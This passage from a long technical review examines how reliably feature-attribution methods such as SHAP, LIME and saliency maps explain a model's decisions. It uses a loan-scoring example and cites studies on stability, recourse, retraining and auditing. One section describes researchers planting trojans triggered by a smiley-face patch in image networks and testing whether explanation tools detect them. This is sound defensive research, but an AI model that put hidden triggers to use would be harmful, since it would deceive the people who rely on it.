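The last column counts changes larger than 95 per cent of those that reruns produced. The model's predictions and accuracy barely changed, so by the usual checks it was as good as before. But most people's SHAP values for age changed by much more than the noise between reruns. The top three features typically stayed the same, so a reader who looked only at those would have missed the change in age's attribution, which was about 5 per cent of the total attribution in the coarsest condition.

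Patel warns against concluding that LIME is the more robust method, because LIME fits a straight line through a function that now changes in steps, which may average the steps away. LIME's noise may also mask a real effect. The score LIME reports for the quality of its own fit did not help to detect these changes, as its median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in every condition, including those where the attributions changed by more than the noise.

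The SHAP values changed because the model received a different input, not because of noise. Patel proved that, for KernelSHAP, the experiment is exactly equivalent to explaining the unchanged model for a person with a rounded age, against a background of people with rounded ages. The sensible remedy is to compute explanations with the same encoding the system uses to make decisions. The figures come from one feature, one dataset and one type of model, so other systems may be more or less sensitive.

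### Small changes to the input

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) tests how much an explanation changes when the model and the method stay fixed and the input changes very slightly. For each input, the test searches nearby points for the one where the explanation changes most relative to the distance moved. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. In another test, a barely visible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff moved the network's probability for that breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but changed the saliency map greatly.

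They concluded that most methods were not robust, and that methods like LIME were less robust than gradient methods. They did not report how much LIME's explanations vary between runs on the same input, so some of the instability they found in LIME may be sampling noise.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also asked whether an explanation should be stable if the model itself is not. For example, a loan model's score might rise steeply at the age of 25. Two applicants aged 24 and 26 would be similar, but age would affect their scores differently, and a correct explanation should reflect that. They suggest that the answer depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging the model needs to see its quirks, while someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data will learn more from the features the model uses consistently.

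Later work showed that smoothing can guarantee stability. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for SmoothGrad and a continuous variant of LIME, the explanations of two inputs x and x′ can differ by at most:

(G / 2σ) · ‖x − x′‖

G is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the amount of smoothing. Doubling σ halves the bound, and a larger G loosens it. But the explanation then describes a smoothed version of the model. In the loan example, the steep rise at age 25 becomes a gradual one over several years, so a supervisor who wanted to know whether the bank has an age cut-off would not see it in the explanation.

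### Explanations that help people change a decision

A refused applicant often wants to know what she could do to be accepted, which researchers call recourse. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved that, for some models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust. A method provides recourse if its attributions point in a direction that would improve the person's result sufficiently, whenever such an improvement is within her reach. It is robust if its output never jumps as the input changes gradually.

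A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Let the score be x², and suppose an applicant needs one more point and can change x by at most 2. At x = 1 she has to raise x, because lowering it by the full 2 only takes her to −1, where the score is 1 again. At x = −1 she has to lower it. The attribution must therefore be positive at 1 and negative at −1. If it changes gradually in between, it must be zero somewhere. An attribution of zero gives no direction, even though everyone between −1 and 1 has a way to gain a point, so the method must either change abruptly or leave some applicant without advice.

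SmoothGrad's attributions change continuously with the input, but they can leave a person without advice. Its attribution for this model is 2x, so a person at x = 0 gets zero, although moving in either direction would help her. Fokkema and his co-authors found the same problem in a program that rejects profile pictures if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. For one rejected photograph, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, although darkening the background would have been enough to get it accepted.

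The theorem does not cover every model, and a linear model, for instance, allows both properties. But a single squared term can be enough to cause the conflict, so Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most models used in practice. Exact ties like x = 0 may be rare, but people with similar data on either side of a tie can get opposite advice. This is not an error in the explainer, because the best way to change the decision is different on each side. Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting the set of all directions that would work. Unlike a single direction, the set can change gradually, but the applicant no longer gets a single answer.

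### Retraining the model

Banks retrain their models regularly, and many training algorithms use random numbers. Even if the data, training procedure, applicants and explainer stay the same, a model retrained with a different random seed may be just as accurate as the old one but use the features differently.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that this puts a limit on rankings of features by importance. They consider features that are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, and ask for three properties. A ranking is faithful if it agrees with the attribution scores computed for the model at hand. It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model. It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of attributions that add up.)

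Income and the ratio of debt to income tend to be correlated in lending data. Suppose one training run produces a model in which income has the higher score, and another produces a model in which the debt ratio does. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models, which is not faithful to the second. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful if two such models exist. Caraker and colleagues show that they do exist when the features play symmetrical roles in the data and the training algorithm has no built-in preference between them. In that case, either feature is equally likely to rank first.

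To measure how common the problem is, they trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68 per cent), at least one pair of correlated features swapped places in the importance ranking in more than 10 per cent of the models. The paper's introduction presents the 68 per cent as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes, but the figure includes swaps between any correlated features, even those near the bottom of the ranking.

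Correlation between features does not by itself make their ranking unstable. In data from the lender Lending Club, three pairs of features were correlated, but none changed places, because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more. In a simulated credit dataset, income and the debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but changed places only 8 per cent of the time. Fixing the training seed does not make rankings stable either. When Caraker and colleagues removed all randomness from training but gave each model a different 80 per cent of the data, the rankings were about as unstable as before.

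The theorem is about importance rankings averaged over many inputs, but the same thing happens to explanations of single decisions. In a simulation with several correlated types of income, 43 per cent of 6,602 refused applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 retrained models the researchers used.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, got a similar result by changing the type of model. Li generated credit scores from a known linear formula with four independent features, then trained several types of model on them, all with low error. The number of credit inquiries had the highest SHAP value for every type of model, but the order of the two least important features varied.

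Caraker and colleagues recommend a method called DASH, which trains several models with different seeds, computes SHAP values for each and reports the average. In tests on synthetic data, pairs of correlated features changed places 16 to 19 per cent of the time with a single model, and 3 to 4 per cent of the time with an average over 25 models. Resampling the data used to compute a single model's SHAP values made no difference, because the variation came from the models. In the simulation of refused applicants, averaging made every main reason stable, with ties between types of income in 12 per cent of cases.

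The average does not show the order of similar features within a group, which appear tied. More important for control, it describes what models trained this way tend to do, while the bank uses only one of them. If that model happens to rely on the debt ratio, the average partly obscures this. For debugging a model in use, Caraker and colleagues themselves recommend that model's own SHAP values, with a warning about instability. Averaging also requires training the model many times, which takes little computing for small tree models but is infeasible for the largest neural networks.

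Another option is to report uncertainty. One version of SHAP ranked two features only if their confidence intervals did not overlap. In the same tests, it had even fewer reversals, between 0.2 and 3.1 per cent, but it left almost half of the pairs unranked.

### Choosing another method

Finally, different methods can explain the same model's decision on the same input differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted it as disagreement when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave a feature opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales. One of them had seen a bankruptcy count towards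 a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. They ran the sampling methods until more samples made no significant difference, or used far more samples than usual, so noise does not explain the disagreements they found. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the importance of patches similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which score individual pixels, had a rank correlation of only 0.001. The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 per cent of responses, the practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

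In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) have since traced much of the disagreement to how a method fills in absent features and how it divides up effects that several features produce together. They propose splitting the inputs into regions where these choices matter little. For the bank's score, this means separating applicants who used a broker from those who applied directly, because the district affects the score only in the first group. Within each group, the linear fit, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree about missed payments and district, provided that the baseline comes from the same group. The split also shows the supervisor that the district's effect depends on whether the applicant used a broker, which she could not learn from any of the original attributions. But a model with many interactions may need more regions than anyone can read.

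*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explainers a goal of training, alongside accuracy. This changes the model rather than the explainers. The resulting model may be easier to explain, but agreement that the developers trained for is weak evidence that the explanations are right.

Agreement between explanations can mislead even when nobody trained for it. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, for sufficiently smooth models, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and one other common condition gives the gradient multiplied by the input, plus a remainder. If two such methods agree, they may be making nearly the same calculation, in which case a supervisor who treats their results as independent is counting the same evidence twice.

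### Stable explanations can be false

The most useful of these tests for an overseer is also the easiest, which is to have the bank rerun the explanation software on the same model with the same input and settings. If the explanation changes substantially, she should not rely on it. If explanations differ after retraining, or between two similar applicants, she has to find out whether the model's behaviour differs too. If it does, the difference in the explanations may be correct, and forcing them to match would hide the difference in behaviour.

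Passing all the stability tests proves much less than failing one because, as Patel points out, an explainer that always returned the same numbers would be perfectly stable. For example, a bank could install software that gives "income" as the main reason for every refusal. That reason would stay the same with new random seeds, small changes to the input and any amount of retraining, even if the model were refusing people because of their district.

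## Whether attributions show what the model relies on

SHAP and integrated gradients can mislead a supervisor who wants to know whether a score depends on a feature, and in which direction. Both methods use the model, and their numbers are correct by their own definitions, so the problem is harder to expose than in software that names income as the reason for every refusal regardless of the model.

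### Different models with the same attribution

Suppose a bank's score depends only on how much credit an applicant already has, x, measured in units of €10,000, and a higher score is better for the applicant. One applicant has €10,000 of credit, so x = 1, and the baseline is an applicant with none, so x = 0. Because there is only one feature, any complete method must attribute the whole difference between the two scores to that feature.

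| Model | Score at x = 0 | Score at x = 1 | Attribution | Score at x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| the larger of x and 1 − x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The models x and 3x − 2x² both get an attribution of 1. But if the applicant takes on another €1,000 of credit, her score rises under x and falls under 3x − 2x², which peaks at €7,500. The model in the bottom row is identical to x for everyone with more than €5,000 of credit. Its attribution is 0 only because it also gives a score of 1 to people with no credit. So increasing a feature with a positive attribution can lower the score, and a feature with an attribution of zero can still affect it.

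People draw these conclusions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and co-authors took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's result.

### A theorem about guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem extends beyond a few awkward curves. They treat the supervisor's question as a hypothesis test. She wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves when one feature of one input changes by at most δ, such as "the score rises with the feature" and "the score falls as the feature rises". She sees the attribution and uses a rule, possibly a randomized one, to decide whether to reject the first description.

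The specificity of her rule is the probability that she keeps "rises" when it is true. The sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when "falls" is true. Both are worst cases, meaning the lowest probability over all the models that fit the description. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 for each. Someone who always rejects gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Whatever the odds, guessing gives a specificity of exactly 1 minus the sensitivity. The theorem is that for every complete and linear method, and for every rule,

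specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the attribution does not guarantee her anything better than a guess.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that at least one training example in the baseline data lies outside the range the question is about. Income meets this condition and a yes-or-no fact such as district does not, although the researchers note that the proof also works for features with more than a few distinct values. The second assumption is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in the specified way near the input and continue piecewise linearly elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

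The proof uses models that depend on only one feature. For these models, completeness and linearity require the attribution to equal the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the function away from the input can therefore shift the baseline average, and so move the attribution to any value, while leaving the model's behaviour near the input unchanged. Bilodeau and his co-authors do this for a rising model and a falling one, giving both the same attribution. The supervisor sees the same number in both cases, so she rejects "rises" with the same probability p. Her specificity is then at most 1 − p and her sensitivity at most p.

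The theorem by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven concerns inputs at which the best direction of change switches. This one applies at every input. (Günther and colleagues have since proved a related result about how much an explanation reveals of the whole model.)

### Experiments on trained networks

The models in the proof are artificial, and networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, five of tabular data, including one of credit applications, and three of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset with different random seeds and computed attributions for 20 test examples per network.

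In the recourse task, the attribution had to show whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it. In the spurious-feature task, it had to show whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. The researchers found the right answers by making 20 copies of each example, changing the feature's value in the copies by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and running the network on them.

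SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but not all. On the images, every method did about as well as guessing. The researchers suspect networks trained on tabular data are often so simple that the local slope is a good guide to what happens a little further away.

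The recourse task was somewhat unfair to SHAP because it treated an attribution above some threshold as a sign that raising the feature would help. Even in a plain weighted sum, an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative SHAP value for income, although a higher income would help her. A careful reader would divide that value by the difference between her income and the average to recover the coefficient. The researchers chose the simpler rule because published applications use it, so their experiment tests common practice well but is a weaker test of what information SHAP values contain. The theorem covers every rule for interpreting the attributions, including the one that recovers the coefficient.

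### Asking the model directly

The theorem describes the worst case over a rich class of models, so it does not show that every attribution is uninformative. A supervisor who knows that the bank's model is additive can still learn a great deal from SHAP values, because the theorem's assumption of a rich class does not hold. But attributions can mislead even when the class of models is simple. Bilodeau and colleagues also examined the small family axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the sign of any complete and linear attribution contradicts the model's slope in between a quarter and a half of cases.

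The theorem does not apply to the gradient because the gradient is not complete. A rule based on the gradient detects, with perfect specificity and sensitivity, whether the model responds to sufficiently small changes in a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even at this task because they still depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far away. For the three credit models, the gradients at x = 1 are 1, −1 and 1, which correctly predict the effect of another €1,000 but are not a reliable guide to the effect of another €20,000.

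For larger changes, the simplest method is to make the change and run the model again. If Ana's supervisor wants to know whether Ana's district matters, the supervisor can set that input to 0 and see the score fall from 2 to 1, whereas the Shapley value for district is 0.5. Direct queries can also take fewer runs of the model. In the recourse experiments, the correct answer took 20 runs of the network per feature. A SHAP explanation of one row of a table averaged over 100 background examples and 500 subsets of features, which means up to 50,000 runs for all the features together.

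Bilodeau and his co-authors worked out how many queries such a test needs. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of a feature, and the supervisor wants to know if moving the feature by up to δ ever changes the output by ε or more. She tries n random values in that range. She never raises a false alarm, and she detects a real effect with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give her a 92 per cent chance. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features she varies together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the researchers estimate that she would need roughly 20,000 runs for a chance above 90 per cent.

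Querying the model directly also requires the supervisor to know which feature to change, such as the district or a watermark. Many people turn to attributions because they don't know which feature to suspect.

### Corrected SHAP scores

Another response is to change what SHAP computes. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) blame SHAP's failures on the function v, which gives the value of knowing a set of features, not on Shapley's formula. Their example is a decision tree with two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ is 0, the output is −0.5 when x₂ is 0 and 1.5 when x₂ is 1.

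At the input (1,1) the output is 1, and it can change only if x₁ changes. Yet if all four inputs are equally likely, the SHAP value of x₁ is 0 and that of x₂ is 0.25. Learning that x₁ is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if x₂ is unknown, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if x₂ is already known to be 1. SHAP averages these two changes, so they cancel. The values are exact, so the zero is not a sampling error.

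In the corrected version, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S keeps the output the same whatever values the other features take, and 0 otherwise. Shapley's formula then gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature scores zero under this definition only if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. A supervisor can therefore conclude from a zero that changing that feature alone would not change this output, but an ordinary SHAP value of zero does not justify that conclusion.

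On the bank's formula x₁ + x₂·x₃, the corrected scores match the results of direct queries. Ana gets one third for each of her three facts, and changing any one of them would lower her risk score by a point. Bea gets 0.5 for her missed payment, 0.5 for applying directly and 0 for her district, and changing her district alone would not affect her risk score. But her missed payment raised her risk score while applying directly kept it down, yet both get 0.5. Corrected scores are never negative, so they show which facts a result depends on but not whether each fact raises or lowers it.

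The corrected scores are also hard to compute. Computing them is NP-hard for some classes of model whose ordinary SHAP values can be calculated quickly, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Létoffé and his co-authors therefore built a faster approximation, which replaces the model's output with a yes-or-no value for whether it matches the original output, then runs the usual SHAP software. They tested it on every possible input of six small decision trees. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 inputs, and the approximation never did. The trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, so these results don't show how often SHAP fails in practice. The researchers also concede that the approximation can, in theory, mislead too.

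*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) concludes that people should be discouraged from using the existing definition at all, because it is unclear when it misleads. This seems too strong for someone who only wants to know how an applicant's score differs from the average, which is the question SHAP was designed to answer, but it is good advice for anyone who reads a zero as "no effect". *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) continues to develop the corrected scores, but so far they are practical only for small models.

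### Randomizing the model

Nobody can write out the correct attribution for a large image network, so researchers have devised tests in which they know at least part of the answer. The best known is in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A network's weights contain everything it learned in training, so replacing them with random numbers should change any explanation of what it learned. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of image networks layer by layer, from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

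Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed even when the whole network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The shape of a bird stayed visible in the map after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, but the correlation between the signed attributions before and after fell to about zero almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the input image remains visible in the map whatever the network does, and a person looking at the map would have had no reason to suspect that the network was broken.

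Later work disputed how much the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, in which case similar maps don't show a flaw in the method. They designed tasks in which the two networks should respond differently. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop now highlighted the right object for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so it passed. Yona and Greenfeld still agreed that an explanation has to depend on the model, but they worried that this requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

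Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. The test favours noisy methods, because two samples of random noise never resemble each other and a map of random noise therefore gets an excellent score. Randomizing from the top also leaves the lower layers intact for much of the test. If those layers do not respond to the grass behind a dog, the grass cannot affect any layer above them, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized. In their occlusion test, which covers parts of the image, Guided Backprop did substantially better than the gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of its result in the randomization test.

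Researchers still use the test, some more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from its own method, SplitLRP, stayed almost identical when the last three layers of a network were randomized. It cites the test's known shortcomings and treats it as a complementary diagnostic. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on detecting crop disease from photographs, applied the test to 40 images of apple leaves. When the final classifier was randomized, the correlation with the original maps was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation rose to 0.81 when the last block of features was randomized as well.

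*FedXCrop* advises caution about SmoothGrad, even though it also highlighted the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM, because much of its map seems to follow the structure of the photograph and not what the classifier learned. Binder's argument suggests a milder reading, that the map correctly shows the intact lower layers responding to leaf spots. On either reading, a map that highlights the diseased spots is weak evidence that the classifier used them to make its prediction.

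Larger networks do not seem to solve the problem. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compared models of different sizes and found that the larger models' explanations were not consistently better at locating the relevant object.

### Removing features and retraining

If an attribution is right, removing the features it ranks highest should reduce the model's accuracy most. But a photograph with many pixels greyed out looks like nothing the network saw in training, so the network's accuracy may collapse for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size of this effect. They greyed out a random 90 per cent of the pixels in a standard set of photographs, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained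 on photographs with the same damage reached 63.5 per cent, so the damaged photographs still held most of the information needed to classify them.

The ROAR benchmark, short for "remove and retrain", tests each attribution method by greying out the pixels it ranks highest in the training and test images. After each removal, five networks are trained from scratch and their accuracy is recorded. A good method should make accuracy fall faster than random removal does. Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than random removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. Two SmoothGrad variants, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging and one that takes their variance, did far better than random removal on all three datasets.

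Although retraining solves one problem, it tests a different network from the one that the attribution explained. Suppose a bank's model relies on income, and the debt ratio contains nearly the same information. A model retrained without income will use the debt ratio and predict almost as well, so income will score as unimportant on the benchmark even though the original model relied on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information is gone, and they recommend measuring accuracy at several levels of removal.

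Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more basic flaw in ROAR. Blurring a saliency map cannot add information about the model, because the blur uses only the map. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a later variant of the benchmark, in 78 of 81.

The reason seems to be the shape of the removed region. On photographs of birds, erasing half of the pixels at random left a retrained network with an accuracy of 71 per cent, while erasing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28 per cent. Neither choice of pixels involved the model. A rectangle can cover the whole bird, but scattered gaps leave enough of the image for the network to fill in the rest. This may partly explain why the squared and variance versions of SmoothGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues had noticed that they tend to remove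 whole objects. A good ROAR score shows that the removed pixels were informative about the label, but it is much weaker evidence that the original network used them.

### Planted flaws

Researchers can come closer to knowing what a model relies on by building a flaw into it themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every training image of one class. They counted a network as flawed if adding the signal to other images made it switch to that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time.

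They then tested saliency methods, including gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, on both flawed and normal networks. When the image contained the signal and the researchers knew what to look for, the methods could detect a flawed network's use of the tag and the stripes, but they did less well with the blur. When no image contained the signal, comparing a flawed network's maps with a normal network's did not conclusively show that anything was wrong. Some maps also highlighted the signal for normal networks that did not use it, so a supervisor could reject a sound model. A user study in the same paper found that the maps were of little benefit to people who had not been told about the signal.

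*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more favourable view. It proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation, and argues that some may detect such flaws even when nobody knows the signal beforehand.

Adebayo and colleagues advise practitioners to compute attributions for images that contain the suspected signal, such as a tag, and for the class that the signal is supposed to trigger. This is sound advice, but practitioners who can follow it don't need the attributions. They already suspect the signal and have images with and without it, so they can add it to other images and count how often the prediction changes. The researchers used this same test to establish which of their networks were flawed.

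In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans in neural networks. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a particular trigger appears. They trained one network to label a photograph a bullfrog if it contained a smiley-face patch. The patch worked 96 per cent of the time, while accuracy on normal images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not have revealed the rule.

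Casper and colleagues then ran 16 attribution methods on images that already contained the patch, which favoured the methods, and measured how well each map matched the patch's location. Most of the methods struggled to beat an edge detector. This measure is somewhat strict, since a network might respond only to the smiley's eyes, and a map that correctly highlighted just the eyes would score poorly. But the edge detector was scored the same way and used no information about the network. They add that a supervisor without images of the trigger could not have used these methods to find it, because an attribution can only concern features of the input. Tools that construct new inputs to provoke a chosen output did better on their benchmark, but also left much room for improvement.

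### Features inside a language model

Attributions can also be calculated for features inside a model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed did this for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that redescribes a network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's prediction.

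Researchers can check such scores inside a network by changing a feature and measuring the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed raised the activity of 116 features one at a time and measured how this shifted GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. For the non-linear probe, the three methods agreed fairly well on which features were important, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. They agreed much less with the measured effects. SHAP and integrated gradients each had a correlation of 0.28 with the size of the effect, but the researchers could not distinguish either method's correlation with its direction from zero.

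In another test, the researchers edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause that expressed a sentiment, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not 79 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. When they deleted the one word that expressed the sentiment, it did so 52 per cent of the time, although GPT-2's output still shifted in the expected direction in 77 per cent of those pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion may cause small shifts in many features, each too small to detect. If larger models behave the same way, attributions will be a poor guide to decisions that depend on missing information, such as a loan refused because the file contains no proof of income.

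The experiment covers one small model, one layer and one task. Its SHAP values explain the probe, but its interventions changed GPT-2. A probe can use a feature that GPT-2 ignores, so some of the disagreement may come from this mismatch rather than from an error in SHAP. A supervisor who explains a probe to learn about the underlying model would face the same problem, and she would not discover it without intervening on the model.

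## Checking explanations supplied by a party one does not trust

Researchers who test attribution methods want the attributions to be right, but a bank that has to justify refusing a loan may have other priorities. Researchers have repeatedly made biased models produce harmless-looking explanations, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) recount in their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A regulator who receives an explanation from the bank therefore needs to know how much of it she can check.

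### Honest and interested explainers

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. The people who give and receive an explanation share a goal in a cooperative context, as when engineers debug their own model, but have conflicting interests in an adversarial one. For example, an applicant refused a loan may want to use the bank's explanation to prove discrimination, so the bank benefits from giving one that nobody can contest.

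The bank can do this without falsifying anything. Depending on the baseline, Ana's Shapley value for district can correctly be 0, 0.5 or 1. An engineer looking for a fault could compute all three, but a bank that wants to avoid questions about district can report only the 0 and document its baseline carefully. The regulator learns less from that 0 than the engineer would, because the bank may have chosen the baseline to hide the effect of district.

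Bordt and colleagues found similar freedom in counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would have reversed the decision, such as €10,000 more income. A common type of model trained on German credit data had more than 100 such explanations for each person. A bad explanation can also be hard to spot by looking at it. In another of their experiments, the SHAP explanations of a breast cancer classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

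They add that people come to trust an explainer through repeated exchanges in which they can test its explanations, because the explainer loses credibility if one proves false. A bank that sends a rejected applicant a single letter risks little credibility by giving a false explanation.

### Comparing explanations with other people's decisions

Even if the bank keeps its model secret and nobody can query it, applicants could pool their letters, or a regulator could collect them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies what an auditor can learn from such records.

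Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define a local explanation as a region R around an input x, together with a simple classifier g that is supposed to match the model f inside that region. For example, a bank might write, "We refuse people who earn less than €25,000 and owe more than €10,000." Here R contains everyone who fits this description, and g outputs "refuse" for all of them. The Anchors method produces explanations of this form. LIME and gradient methods don't state a region, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg interpret them as giving a linear classifier for a small neighbourhood of x.

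The local loss is the share of cases in the region for which the explanation gives the wrong decision:

L(x) = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R ]

The locality λ is the smallest share of real inputs that falls inside any of the explainer's regions. The auditor receives n randomly drawn applications, each with its decision and explanation. She chooses γ, the highest local loss she will accept, and estimates the share of explanations whose local loss exceeds it.

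Suppose a bank explains a loan decision by citing a rule, and an auditor has 10,000 applicants' files to check it against. If the rule covers 1 per cent of applicants, about 100 of the files fit it, and she can count how many of those people got a loan. If the rule covers one applicant in a million, probably no other file fits, so the bank could have made the rule up and nothing in her records would contradict it.

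Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an auditing procedure that splits the files in two and tests the explanations in one half against the decisions in the other. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of files it needs is at most

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

Here ε₁ is the relative error she accepts in the threshold γ, and ε₂ is the error she accepts in the final share. With a locality of 1 per cent and both γ and ε₁ set to 0.1, the second term is already a million.

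They also proved that no auditor can do much better in the worst case. For any auditing method and almost any distribution of data, there is a model and an explainer for which her estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if she has no more than

c / (ε · λ^(1 − c′ε))

files, where ε is the larger of the two tolerances and c and c′ are constants. When the tolerances are small, the exponent is close to 1, so the data she needs grow roughly as 1/λ. If the regions become ten times smaller, she needs about ten times as many files. This holds even when the explanations are as simple as the bank's rule about income and debt. Some explainers are easier to audit than this suggests. Because λ is a minimum, an explainer with mostly large regions and a few tiny ones has a very low locality, although the auditor could check most of its explanations.

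Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider a low local loss necessary for trusting an explanation, but not sufficient. If nearly everyone who fits the bank's rule also lives in one district, the rule may match every decision in its region even though the model looks only at district. (Different models can also share an attribution, so even a correctly computed one may leave the auditor unsure how the model behaves.)

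Neither bound applies to SHAP, because a SHAP value of −0.20 for income doesn't define a region or predict anyone else's decision. This doesn't make SHAP easier to check. An applicant who knows her score and the baseline score can check that the values add up to the difference between them, but any list of invented numbers with the right total would pass the same check.

### The three spheres

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an example in which an accurate explanation can cover only a tiny region. The data lie on three concentric spheres of almost the same radius, with a third of the data on each. The model answers "yes" on the inner and outer spheres and "no" on the middle one. An explanation consists of a ball around the input and a linear classifier that divides the ball with a flat cut.

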